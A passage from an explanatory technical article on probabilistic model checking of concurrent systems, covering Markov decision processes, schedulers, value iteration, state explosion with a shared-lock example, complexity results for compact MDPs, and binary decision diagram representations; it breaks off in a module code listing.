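# State explosion in the verification of concurrent probabilistic systems, and whether symbolic methods avoid building the product

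## Concurrent probabilistic systems and what verifying them computes

Probabilistic model checking verifies systems that behave partly at random, such as communication protocols, fault-tolerant hardware and randomised algorithms. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model with finitely many states and writes a requirement, such as "the message arrives with probability at least 0.99", in a formal language. A program called a model checker then computes whether the model meets the requirement. It accounts for all of the system's possible runs, whereas simulation samples only some of them.

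Probabilistic model checking dates from the 1980s. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace it to the difficulty of proving randomised algorithms correct, especially when several processes run at once. They give the example of Herman's algorithm, which lets a network recover from a bad configuration. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations take longest to recover on average, and tested the conjecture with a probabilistic model checker. Proving it by hand took other researchers more than ten years.

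Many of these systems consist of components that run in parallel, and a checker has to track their joint state. The number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of components, which is known as the state explosion problem. Remedies differ in how much of the joint model they still construct.

### Chance and choice

Some of the probabilities in a model represent faults, such as a wireless link dropping a message or a sensor failing. The rest represent randomness that designers add deliberately. Two identical devices using the same channel may collide forever if they follow the same deterministic rule, so protocols such as Bluetooth break the tie by making devices wait for random times.

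Concurrency adds a different kind of uncertainty. The order in which processes take their steps depends on load, network delays and the operating system, and modellers usually have no good basis for assigning it a probability. They therefore treat the order as nondeterministic, which means the model allows several possible next steps without saying how likely each one is. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, also use nondeterminism for environments whose behaviour is unknown and for parts of a system too complex to model in full.

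When the order in which processes take steps is left open, a guarantee has to hold for every order. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis therefore count a concurrent program as correct only if it satisfies its specification with probability 1 in the worst case.

### A lock shared by n processes

A small example can carry most of the ideas. It adapts PRISM's *Example 1*, a two-process model in the manual of that widely used probabilistic model checker. There are n identical processes and one lock, which at most one process may hold. Each process is idle, waiting for the lock, or critical (holding it), and decides at random when to ask for it:

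```
process i
  idle                                   ->  0.8: idle      +  0.2: waiting
  waiting, no other process critical     ->  1.0: critical
  critical                               ->  0.5: critical  +  0.5: idle
```

Each line is a guarded command. The guard, left of the arrow, is the condition under which the process may take the step. The right side lists the possible results with their probabilities. A guard may depend on the states of other processes, but a command changes only the state of its own process.

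For n = 2, write I, W and C for the three local states, so that WI means that process 1 waits while process 2 is idle. There are nine pairs. CC never occurs, because the guard on the second command stops a process from entering while the other is critical. The complete model has these eight states:

| State | If process 1 moves | If process 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| II | 0.8 II, 0.2 WI | 0.8 II, 0.2 IW |
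| IW | 0.8 IW, 0.2 WW | 1.0 IC |
| IC | 0.8 IC, 0.2 WC | 0.5 IC, 0.5 II |
| WI | 1.0 CI | 0.8 WI, 0.2 WW |
| WW | 1.0 CW | 1.0 WC |
| WC | cannot move | 0.5 WC, 0.5 WI |
| CI | 0.5 CI, 0.5 II | 0.8 CI, 0.2 CW |
| CW | 0.5 CW, 0.5 IW | cannot move |

Real protocols are bigger than the lock example. In PRISM's model of Pnueli and Zuck's mutual exclusion protocol, each process has 16 local states and chooses nondeterministically when to leave the initial one, whereas the lock example uses a biased coin for this choice.

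### Markov chains, decision processes and schedulers

In a Markov chain, every state has exactly one probability distribution over successor states. The chain consists of a set of states S, an initial state, and a matrix P whose entry P(s, t) is the probability of going from s to t, so every row sums to 1. The probability of a finite path is the product of the entries for its transitions.

The lock becomes a Markov chain if the process that moves is also chosen at random. For Markov chains, PRISM picks each enabled command with equal probability. From II, the system then stays in II with probability 0.8 and goes to WI or IW with probability 0.1 each. The path from II through WI to CI has probability 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05.

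A Markov decision process (MDP) keeps the two columns of the table separate. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over successor states. At each step, an action is chosen, and then the successor is drawn at random from that action's distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), which describes the model checker Storm, defines a Markov chain as an MDP with only one action in each state.

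The rule that picks the actions is called a scheduler, policy, strategy or adversary. In general it is a function from the history so far to an action available in the current state, and it may randomise. An event has a definite probability only once a scheduler is fixed, because then only chance remains and the MDP behaves as a Markov chain. For example, if a fair coin picks who moves, each process has probability one half of getting the lock first from II, by symmetry. The probability that process 1 gets it first is 1 under a scheduler that always runs process 1, and 0 under one that always runs process 2.

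Verification therefore computes maximum and minimum probabilities over all schedulers. For a set T of target states, the maximum reachability probability from a state s is the largest probability, under any scheduler, of ever entering T from s, and the minimum is the smallest. Forejt and colleagues note that, for each extreme, some scheduler attains it with choices that depend only on the current state and are never randomised, so schedulers with memory need not be considered.

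The worst case can be harsher than a designer intends. The minimum probability that process 1 ever obtains the lock is 0, because a scheduler may ignore that process forever. Many analyses therefore admit only fair schedulers. De Alfaro, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2000), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Processes using MTBDDs and the Kronecker Representation*, call a scheduler fair if it takes a choice infinitely often whenever that choice becomes available infinitely often. With only fair schedulers, the minimum for process 1 rises to 1. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985) had already analysed the worst-case probability of termination under fair interleaving.

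How finely a model divides an action into steps also matters, because a scheduler can intervene between any two steps. PRISM's model of Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol splits a process's random draw into two steps, with a rule that no other process can move between them. Without that rule, a scheduler could keep the process from ever completing its draw.

### Questions with the answer 0 or 1

Checking a qualitative property means determining only whether a probability is 0 or 1, while checking a quantitative property means computing its value. This difference considerably affects how much computation is needed, because a qualitative answer depends on which transitions are possible and not on how likely they are. In the lock example, every qualitative answer would stay the same if the processes requested the lock with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2.

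Graph search is enough to answer such questions. To find the states whose maximum probability of reaching T is 0, the search starts with the set T and repeatedly adds every state that has some action with a positive chance of leading into the set, until there are no more to add. The states outside the final set cannot reach T under any scheduler. With CC as the target, the search adds none of the eight states in the table, which proves that the two processes never hold the lock together. A similar but nested search finds the states where the maximum probability is 1.

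In the lock as written, every reachability question without a deadline is of this kind. Each random choice in the table either stays in the current state or moves to one other state, so a scheduler that repeats the choice eventually reaches the other state with probability 1. Intermediate values appear once there is a deadline, a random scheduler or an unrecoverable fault. For example, the maximum probability that process 1 holds the lock within three steps of II is 0.36, because process 1 has two chances to ask and needs one further step to enter.

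### Computing the number

For quantitative properties the checker solves a system of equations with one unknown, x(s), for each state. In the maximum case x(s) is 1 for states in T and 0 for states from which T is out of reach. For every other state,

x(s) = maxₐ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t)

where a ranges over the actions available in s, t ranges over the states, and P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from s to t. In words, the value of a state is the average value of its successors under the best action. The minimum case has min in place of max. The list of all the x(s) is the value vector.

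The equations for maximum probabilities can have several solutions, and the smallest solution gives the true probabilities. For example, suppose a state has one action that returns to the same state and another that gives a 0.5 probability of reaching the target. Its equation, x = max(x, 0.5), holds for both x = 0.5 and x = 0.9, but the true probability is 0.5 because repeating the first action doesn't increase the chance of reaching the target.

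Value iteration is the usual way to approximate the solution. It starts with 1 for target states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly evaluates the right-hand side with the current values to get new ones. After k rounds, x(s) is the maximum probability of reaching T within k steps.

Forejt and colleagues work through a four-state example, a system that tries to complete a task. From s0 it always goes to s1. In s1 it has two options. The safe action succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns to s0. The risky action succeeds or fails for good with probability 0.5 each. Success (s2) has value 1 throughout and failure (s3) has value 0, so only two entries of the vector change:

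| Round | x(s0) | x(s1) | Better action in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | max(0.3, 0.5) = 0.5 | risky |
| 2 | 0.5 | max(0.3, 0.5) = 0.5 | risky |
| 3 | 0.5 | max(0.6 · 0.5 + 0.3, 0.5) = 0.6 | safe |
| 23 | 0.74849 | 0.74909 | safe |

The gamble is better when little time is left, but from the third round on the safe action is worth more because it gives a chance to try again. For a scheduler that always takes the safe action, x = 0.6x + 0.3, so the exact answer is 0.75.

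If the computation halts once no value changes by more than 0.001, it stops at round 23, when the value for s0 is still 0.00151 too low. Small changes therefore do not prove that the limit is near. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) explains, for the wider setting of games, that iteration from below gives no practical bound on the remaining distance. The remedy is to compute an upper bound as well and stop when the two bounds are close. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes this as interval value iteration. It needs a second vector as long as the first.

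The number of rounds varies widely. Forejt and colleagues needed 70,681 rounds and 369 seconds on one model of a randomised consensus protocol with 166,016 states, but only 59 rounds and a quarter of a second to check a property of a network protocol with 1,460,287 states. Better bounds can reduce the number of rounds. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) contains a Markov chain on which iteration with two bounds takes 682 rounds to reach a precision of 10⁻⁶, while sound value iteration takes one. Sound value iteration also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps, and uses it to limit what the undecided runs can add. All these variants still keep numbers for every undecided state.

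### Two things called a product

The table for the lock is the product, or parallel composition, of its components, and its states are tuples of component states. The standard formal model is Segala's probabilistic automaton, which *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) describes as enriching MDPs with an operator for parallel composition. In the lock only one process moves at a time, but components can also share actions. When two components share an action, both move together and their probabilities multiply. On any other action, one component moves and the other stays where it is.

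Forejt and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that switches off a machine. The controller should send a warning and then a shutdown command, but with probability 0.2 the warning fails to go out. A machine that receives the command without the warning fails to shut down correctly with probability 0.1. In the composed system the probability of failure is 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02.

"Product" can also mean the combination of a model with an automaton for the property being checked. Some requirements are about the order of events, which the current state of a model may not record. For "the warning comes before the shutdown", Forejt and colleagues use an automaton with three states: neither event yet, warning first, and shutdown first. They pair each state of the controller with a state of this automaton and let the two advance together, which gives six reachable pairs. The requirement fails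 exactly when the system reaches a pair that contains "shutdown first", which happens with probability 0.2. Checking the order of events therefore reduces to computing a reachability probability, which can be done by value iteration.

The product of a model and a property automaton grows with the property. For a formula in linear temporal logic, a common language for stating properties, the automaton may need a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length, although in practice it is usually much smaller than the model. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) addresses the cost of complex properties for Markov chains. For a fixed property, the method replaces certain sequences of transitions with single transitions, without changing the probability that the property is satisfied. State explosion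 from concurrency arises in the product of the components, and "product" without qualification refers to that product below.

### Three questions for every method

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed that, for a fixed specification, checking a concurrent probabilistic program takes time quadratic in the size of the product, which is the program with all its components already combined. The main question about a method is therefore how much of the product it needs.

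1. **Does it list the product's states?** It may not have to. For any n, the reachable states of the lock are exactly the tuples with at most one critical process, and that phrase describes the whole set without naming a single member.
2. **Does it build the product's transition relation in any form?** Three commands per process already determine every transition of the lock. A method can combine them into one large matrix or diagram, or work with the separate pieces.
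3. **Does it need a value for every product state?** The equation for the initial state refers to the values of its successors, theirs to further successors, and so on. Forejt and colleagues point out that solving the equations yields the probability for all states, even if the user wanted only one.

The classical workflow that Volk and colleagues describe expands a high-level description into an explicit model with its transition matrix, then solves the equations over that model. De Alfaro and colleagues avoided listing the states by storing the transition matrix as a decision diagram, a compressed graph that shares repeated parts. They still constructed the matrix for the whole system, and for quantitative properties the limiting factor was the size of the probability vector.

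## Why the product grows exponentially with the number of components

A state of the product specifies the local state of every component. If each component has m local states, each added component multiplies the number of possible combinations by m, so n components have up to mⁿ product states. If the components have different numbers of local states, those numbers multiply in the same way. A shared variable multiplies this maximum by the number of values it can take. In PRISM's model of Pnueli and Zuck's protocol, each process has 16 local states, so ten processes have up to 16¹⁰ product states, about 1.1 trillion.

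The number of local states in a component can also grow exponentially, because the numbers of values its variables can take multiply. *Computational Approaches for Stochastic Shortest Path on Succinct MDPs* (Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest case, in which n Boolean variables lead to 2ⁿ states. If a modeller adds a counter from 0 to 99 to each of ten processes, the counters alone contribute a factor of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

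The components' sizes multiply because the components run in parallel. Twenty components of three states each have 3²⁰ tuples of states, about 3.5 billion. If the same components ran one after another, only one would be active at any time and their sizes would add, giving 60 states in total. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) studies MDPs with this sequential structure, in which the state space is divided among the parts.

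Meanwhile, the text of the model grows only linearly with the number of processes. The lock from the previous section needs three commands per process, so twenty processes take sixty commands. The size of the product is therefore exponential in the length of the model's text.

### Counting the states of the lock

The mⁿ tuples are the potential states. The reachable states are those that the system can enter from its initial state, and only these matter for verification. In the lock, the guard on entry allows at most one critical process. If no process is critical, each of the n processes is idle or waiting, which gives 2ⁿ states. If exactly one is critical, there are n choices for that process and 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements of the others. The total is 2ⁿ + n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ reachable states.

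| Processes | Potential states | Reachable states | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 6,144 | 71,680 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 11,534,336 | 251,658,240 |
| 40 | 1.2 · 10¹⁹ | 2.3 · 10¹³ | 9.7 · 10¹⁴ |

Storing one 8-byte number per reachable state takes 92 megabytes with 20 processes and about 185 terabytes with 40.

The guard makes a growing share of the tuples unreachable. About one in 300 is reachable for n = 20, and about one in 527,000 for n = 40. But the number of reachable states still grows exponentially, because each new process slightly more than doubles it. Without the guard, each new process would triple it.

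A stricter rule could remove the exponential growth by letting a process request the lock only while all the others are idle. At most one process is then away from its idle state at any time, so there are 2n + 1 reachable states, or 41 for n = 20, but the system has almost no concurrency. In general, if at most k processes can be away from idle at once, for some fixed k, the number of states grows polynomially, roughly like nᵏ. The growth becomes exponential when the number of processes that can be busy at once grows with n, which is usually the reason for having many processes.

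### What interleaving adds, and what chance adds

Interleaving, in which components take their steps one at a time in any order, is only partly responsible for state explosion in probabilistic systems, though it often gets the blame.

Consider n processes that each flip one coin and stop. Each is in one of three local states: not yet flipped, heads or tails. If they flip one at a time, every combination can occur, so the product has 3ⁿ states. If they all flip in the same step, only the initial state and the 2ⁿ outcomes can occur. With ten processes, the product has 59,049 states in the first case and 1,025 in the second.

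If each coin flip is replaced by a step with only one possible result, interleaving gives 2ⁿ states, because any subset of the processes may have moved already. If all the processes move together, there are only two states, before and after the step. With coin flips, moving together still leaves 2ⁿ outcomes, so independent random choices produce exponentially many states even without interleaving.

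Ten processes can take one step each in 3,628,800 different orders. Each order is a path through the product, but the product doesn't store the orders separately, because orders that lead to the same tuple share a state.

Interleaving also increases the number of transitions, since each state has to offer a move for every process that can take one. For the lock, count each possible result of each enabled command as one transition. In a state with no critical process, an idle process contributes two transitions and a waiting one contributes one, an average of 1.5 per process over all such states. In a state with a critical process, that process contributes two, and each of the others contributes two if idle and none if waiting, an average of one. The total is

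2ⁿ · 1.5n + n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ · (n + 1) = n(n + 4) · 2ⁿ⁻¹

which agrees with the 24 transitions in the table for two processes in the previous section. For n = 20 there are almost 22 transitions per state. At 12 bytes each (eight for the probability and four for the number of the successor state) they need about 3 gigabytes, over thirty times as much as the values. A program that stores the product explicitly therefore tends to run out of room for transitions first, although a decision diagram can hold the same transitions in far less space.

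### The further factor from the property

Pairing the product with a property automaton of q states can multiply the number of states by up to q.

The factor is often small. An automaton with three states is enough for "process 1 gets the lock before process 2", as it was for the warning and the shutdown in the previous section. With 20 processes, the product has 33,554,432 reachable pairs, slightly less than three times the 11,534,336 states of the lock model.

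A requirement that mentions every component makes the product even larger. To determine whether every process has held the lock at least once, an automaton must track which ones already have, and there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. The number of reachable pairs of system state and automaton state is 4ⁿ + n · 4ⁿ⁻¹, about 6.6 trillion for n = 20. The checker can sometimes split the requirement up. If each process is certain to get the lock eventually, then it is certain that all of them will, so twenty checks with tiny automata are enough. But the probability that all twenty have had the lock by some deadline can't be calculated from the twenty separate probabilities, because the processes compete for the same lock.

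The doubly exponential worst case for linear temporal logic arises in two stages. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005) give a running time for systems without probabilities proportional to |S| · 2^|φ|, where |S| is the number of states and |φ| the length of the formula. This is only singly exponential in |φ| because the automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that its choice of transition can depend on how the run will continue. For an MDP, the usual construction needs a deterministic automaton, and determinization can make the automaton exponentially larger again.

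An example shows where both exponentials come from. Suppose a system emits a sequence of k-bit words, then a marker, then one last word, and the requirement is that the last word also appeared before the marker. A formula of length roughly k² can express this. A nondeterministic automaton can guess, on reading a word, that it will return after the marker, so it has to store only that word, which is one of 2ᵏ possibilities. A deterministic automaton has to store the set of all words seen so far, and there are 2^(2ᵏ) such sets, which is more than 4 billion for k = 5.

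Guessing would give wrong answers in a probabilistic system. If the system draws the last word at random, a guess made before the draw will usually be wrong, and the computed probability will be too low. A deterministic automaton has exactly one run for each run of the system, so pairing it with the system leaves all probabilities unchanged.

### Why no method is fast on every input

The counts so far show that the product is large, but not that a checker has to build it. A cleverer method might compute the answer directly from the sixty commands, though complexity theory limits what such a method can achieve.

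The limit depends on what counts as the input. If the input is an explicit MDP, with all its states and transitions written out, there are methods that take time polynomial in its size. One is linear programming: minimise the sum of all x(s), subject to

x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for every state s and action a

with x(s) = 1 for target states and no negative values. The solution gives the maximum reachability probabilities. For the lock with 20 processes, this program has 11.5 million unknowns and about 131 million inequalities.

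If the input is instead a compact description, also called succinct or factored, the same method takes exponential time, because the description may be exponentially shorter than the MDP. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use descriptions with one small decision tree per variable for each action. In their sandcastle example, the two variables are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Two variables give four states, but forty variables would give about a trillion, described by only forty trees per action. Several common notations translate into one another in polynomial time, so the results carry over.

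P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, and EXPTIME contains those that a program can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in that length. A problem is EXPTIME-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in EXPTIME, and EXPTIME-complete if it is also in EXPTIME. Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide, from a compact description, whether some plan reaches the goal with sufficient probability. In model checking, a plan is called a scheduler.

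Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give a reduction that shows where the hardness comes from. They use rewards, but the idea is easier to see with the probability of reaching a target. It starts from a Boolean circuit, a network of AND and OR gates whose inputs have fixed values, and from the question whether the output is 1. The MDP walks through this circuit backwards:

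- Each gate is a state, and the walk begins at the output gate.
- At an OR gate, the scheduler chooses which of the gate's two inputs to visit next.
- At an AND gate, a fair coin chooses.
- The targets are the circuit inputs with value 1.

If the output is 1, the scheduler can always move from an OR gate to an input with value 1, and both inputs of each AND gate the walk reaches have value 1, so the walk reaches a target with probability 1. If the output is 0, the coin may pick an input with value 0 at every AND gate, and both inputs of an OR gate with value 0 are also 0, so the walk misses the targets with positive probability. For example, in (a OR b) AND c with a = 0 and b = 1, the maximum probability is 1 if c = 1 and 1/2 if c = 0. NOT gates require one extra bit, which records whether the walk has passed an odd number of them. If it has, AND and OR swap roles, and so do 0 and 1.

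Up to this point the MDP is about as big as the circuit. The exponential growth comes from using a small circuit S to describe a circuit C that is too big to write down. Given the binary number of a gate in C and an index, S returns the number of the corresponding neighbour and the type of gate. With 60-bit numbers, C can have 2⁶⁰ gates. Finding the output of C from S is known to be EXPTIME-complete. In the corresponding compact MDP, the state consists of the current gate's number, its type, the NOT bit, a random bit and some auxiliary variables for running S. Each step runs S to find the next gate. The MDP has exponentially many states, but its compact description can be written in polynomial time.

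A method that solved every compact MDP in polynomial time would therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, making P equal to EXPTIME. Hartmanis and Stearns proved a theorem in 1965 that implies the two classes differ, and *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) uses it for a similar argument. So no such method exists, whether it uses decision diagrams, abstraction or a data structure not yet invented, and this conclusion doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

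The result closest to concurrent systems comes from *State explosion in almost-sure probabilistic reachability* (Laroussinie and Sproston, 2007), which shows that deciding whether probabilistic systems operating in parallel can reach a set of states with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. This qualitative question needs only graph search on the product. Avoiding the calculation of exact probabilities therefore doesn't help in the worst case, because the graph itself is exponentially large.

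Approximating the value may not help either. Lusena and colleagues proved that computing the optimal expected reward of a compact MDP to within a fixed error is also EXPTIME-hard. But their proof uses very large rewards, so it doesn't by itself rule out a fast method for approximating a probability, which is at most 1.

### Markov chains and deadlines

For compactly described Markov chains, the corresponding class is PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given plan reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold is PSPACE-complete if the plan may contain loops. Their hardness proof uses only one action, so there are no choices and the model is a Markov chain. The chain's variables encode the memory of an arbitrary computer program, one variable per bit,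 and each transition executes one step of the program. Every transition is deterministic, so the difficulty comes entirely from the compact description.

PSPACE lies between P and EXPTIME. A polynomial-time method for compact Markov chains would imply that P equals PSPACE, which Littman and colleagues describe as possible but not generally believed. This hardness result is therefore slightly weaker than the one for MDPs, which doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

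Comparing a Markov chain's probability with a threshold is in PSPACE, so a program can in principle do it without storing a value for every product state. It recomputes intermediate results whenever it needs them, which may take exponential time. For MDPs, no such method exists unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME. Practical checkers store the values because recomputing them would take far too long.

A limit on the number of steps makes compact models easier, at least in theory:

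| Problem | Explicit model | Compact model |
|---|---|---|
| MDP, no step limit | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| MDP, polynomially many steps | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Markov chain, no step limit | PL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Markov chain, polynomially many steps | PL-complete | PP-complete |

Problems in PL, a class inside P, can be solved very fast in parallel, whereas researchers generally doubt that P-complete problems can. The standard example of a problem in PP is deciding whether more than half of all assignments to the n variables of a Boolean formula make it true. Littman and colleagues turn this into a chain that, in one step, sets every variable by a coin flip and then evaluates the formula. The probability of success is the fraction of satisfying assignments, so computing a probability for even a single step of a compact model can amount to counting over 2ⁿ cases.

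These results apply only when the step limit is small. A single large counter, whether it tracks steps or cost, can make verification as hard as many small components can. A limit of a trillion steps takes only 40 binary digits to write. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding an optimal policy for a step limit written in binary is EXPTIME-complete, even if the MDP is explicit. Value iteration then needs one round per step, and the exact values can grow to exponentially many digits. For cost budgets, *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) considers models with a single counter that only increases, and shows that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for MDPs and in PSPACE for Markov chains.

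### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness result shows that every method is slow on some inputs, but it doesn't show whether the models engineers write are among them. Lusena and colleagues make the same point about approximation. Existing algorithms are both fast and close to the optimum on many instances, but nobody can guarantee this for all instances.

The hardness proofs use inputs whose variables together simulate an arbitrary circuit or computer program, so each step may depend on all of them in a complicated way. In the lock, by contrast, what a process does depends on the others only through whether any of them is critical. The lock's processes are also interchangeable, so merging states that differ only in which process is which leaves a few dozen states.

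Identical components don't always make a problem easy, though. In *Optimally Controlling a Random Population*, Gimbert, Mascle and Totzke (2024) consider a controller that sends the same command to every member of a population. The members are copies of one automaton, and each carries out the command with its own random result. Deciding whether the controller can gather all of them in target states with probability 1, for every finite population size, is also EXPTIME-complete.

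Other restrictions do lead to fast methods. Chatterjee and colleagues consider MDPs written as a simple program loop with linear arithmetic, and compute an upper bound on the maximum expected reward in time polynomial in the program's length. In one of their examples, a gambler with x tokens repeatedly picks one of two games, winning with probability 0.4 in the first and 0.3 in the second. A win adds one token and gives a reward of 1, a loss removes one token, and play ends when the tokens run out. Because x has no upper limit, there are infinitely many states.

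Yet two short calculations are enough to show that the expected total reward is at most 2x. For each game, add the expected reward of one round to the expected value of the bound afterwards:

first game: 0.4 · (1 + 2(x + 1)) + 0.6 · 2(x − 1) = 2x

second game: 0.3 · (1 + 2(x + 1)) + 0.7 · 2(x − 1) = 2x − 0.5

Neither result exceeds 2x, so the bound holds whatever the gambler does, and the gambler reaches it by always playing the first game. The calculation lists no states, builds no transition relation and stores no value vector, because one formula represents all the values. But the method works only for a narrow class of models, namely programs with a single loop whose condition compares two linear expressions and whose updates are linear. The lock doesn't fit, because its guards make the steps of one process depend on the local states of the others.

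## How decision diagrams store the product without listing its states

The phrase "at most one process is critical" describes all reachable states of the lock. Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) let a checker compute with such a description instead of a list of states. A BDD represents a set of states as an often small graph, and programs can combine, compare and transform these graphs without listing the individual states.

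### States as rows of bits

A checker first encodes each state as a fixed number of bits. Each process in the lock has three local states, so two bits are enough. Bit c is 1 if the process is critical, and bit w is 1 if it is waiting. Written in the order cw, idle is 00, waiting is 01 and critical is 10, and 11 is unused. A state of three processes becomes six bits, c₁w₁c₂w₂c₃w₃. A set of states becomes a Boolean function of these bits that is 1 for members of the set and 0 for everything else.

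A decision tree is the simplest picture of such a function. Each node tests one bit and has two branches, and every path ends in 0 or 1. The tree has 63 tests for six bits and about a trillion for the 40 bits of 20 processes. Miner and Parker, in *Symbolic Representations and Analysis of Large Probabilistic Systems*, explain how a BDD shrinks it. All paths must test the bits in the same order, and two rules then remove what is superfluous:

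- If two nodes test the same bit and their branches lead to the same places, the program keeps only one of them and redirects the other's incoming arrows to it.
- If both branches of a node lead to the same place, the test makes no difference. The program deletes the node and lets its incoming arrows skip to that place.

For "at most one process is critical" with three processes, eight tests remain:

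| Node | Bit tested | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | c₁ | N2 | V1 |
| V1 | w₁ | O2 | 0 |
| N2 | c₂ | N3 | V2 |
| V2 | w₂ | O3 | 0 |
| O2 | c₂ | O3 | 0 |
| N3 | c₃ | 1 | V3 |
| V3 | w₃ | 1 | 0 |
| O3 | c₃ | 1 | 0 |

A path is at an N node if no earlier process is critical, and at an O node if one is. The V nodes exclude the unused code 11. If process 1 is idle, process 2 waiting and process 3 critical, the bits are 00 01 10 and the path runs through N1, N2, N3 and V3 to 1. If processes 1 and 3 are both critical, it runs through N1, V1, O2 and O3 to 0. No path tests whether a non-critical process is idle or waiting, because the second rule deletes those tests.

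Each additional process adds three tests, so n processes need 3n − 1. The 11.5 million states of 20 processes need 59 tests, and the 23 trillion states of 40 processes need 119. The growth is linear because the tests for later processes depend on only one fact about the earlier ones, which is whether any of them is critical. In general, the width of a BDD at each level is the number of cases the earlier bits can produce that still lead to different results for the later bits.

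The checker can count the states without listing them. It works up from the bottom, computing for each node how many assignments of the remaining bits lead to 1, and doubling the number for every bit that an arrow skips. In the table this gives 20 at N1, which matches the formula 2ⁿ + n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ from the previous section.

### Combining two diagrams

For a fixed order of the bits, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced BDD. Programs keep all nodes in a shared table without duplicates, so they can check whether two sets are equal by comparing two memory addresses.

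Most other work relies on an operation named Apply, which takes two diagrams and an operator such as "and", and returns the diagram of the combined function. Apply starts from the two top nodes and moves down both diagrams together. At each pair of nodes, it takes the earliest bit that either node tests, computes the result for 0 and for 1, and joins the two results under a new node. It stops descending once the values at the ends of the paths determine the result.

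Suppose the checker wants to confirm that processes 1 and 2 never hold the lock together. The condition "c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 1" has a BDD with two nodes, E1 for c₁ and E2 for c₂. Apply intersects it with the diagram in the table:

- At the pair (N1, E1), c₁ = 0 gives 0 because of E1, and c₁ = 1 leads to (V1, E2).
- At (V1, E2), w₁ = 1 gives 0 because of V1, and w₁ = 0 leads to (O2, E2).
- At (O2, E2), c₂ = 0 gives 0 because of E2, and c₂ = 1 gives 0 because of O2.

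Every branch ends in 0, so the intersection is empty. The proof takes three pairs of nodes and would take the same three with 20 processes.

Apply caches the result for every pair, so it never processes a pair twice. The number of steps is therefore at most proportional to |B₁| · |B₂|, the product of the two node counts. But this bound covers only a single operation. The result can have up to |B₁| · |B₂| nodes, and the next operation can multiply the size again, so a long chain of operations can still produce exponentially many nodes, as the hardness results in the previous section suggest.

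Developers rarely write these operations from scratch. *A Comparative Study of BDD Packages for Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking*, by van Dijk, Hahn and colleagues, describes CUDD, a library from the University of Colorado, as the default in most symbolic checkers.

### From sets to matrices

A transition matrix contains probabilities, so its diagram needs end values other than 0 and 1. A multi-terminal BDD (MTBDD) has the same structure as a BDD, but its paths can end in any number. Apply works as before, with addition or multiplication as the operator.

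Each matrix entry P(s, t) belongs to a pair of states, so the diagram has two copies of every bit, such as c₁ for the row s and c₁′ for the column t. The bits of both states determine a path to an end node that holds the probability. All zero entries share one end node.

The usual order interleaves the two copies: c₁, c₁′, w₁, w₁′, c₂, c₂′ and so on. The identity matrix, which has 1 where the row equals the column and 0 elsewhere, shows why this helps. Each row bit is followed directly by the column bit that must match it, so the diagram has to track at most one unmatched bit at a time. *On the use of MTBDDs for performability analysis and verification of stochastic systems* (Hermanns, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2002) gives the diagram's size in this order as 3k + 2 nodes for k bits. If all the row bits come first, the diagram has to keep 2ᵏ rows apart until the column bits begin, which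 takes 3 · 2ᵏ − 1 nodes. For the 40 bits of 20 processes, that is 122 nodes in the interleaved order and 3.3 trillion in the other. Identity matrices matter because they describe components that stay in the same state, as most components do at each step when a system interleaves their moves.

An MDP's transition matrix has several rows for each state, one per action. Miner and Parker treat the choice of action as a third index alongside the row and the column, so the diagram needs extra variables to encode it.

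The first model-checking procedure based on MTBDDs dates from 1997, according to de Alfaro and colleagues, and it handled only Markov chains. Their own tool followed in 2000, and Miner and Parker credit it as the first concrete implementation for MDPs.

### Translating the commands module by module

De Alfaro and colleagues build the matrix directly from the text of the model. Their example has two modules, each with one variable that ranges from 0 to 2. It closely resembles the lock if one reads 0 as idle, 1 as waiting and 2 as critical:

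```
module 1
  x = 0              ->  0.5: x' = 0  +  0.5: x' = 1
  x = 1 and y <= 1   ->  1.0: x' = 2
  x = 1 and y = 2    ->  1.0: x' = 1
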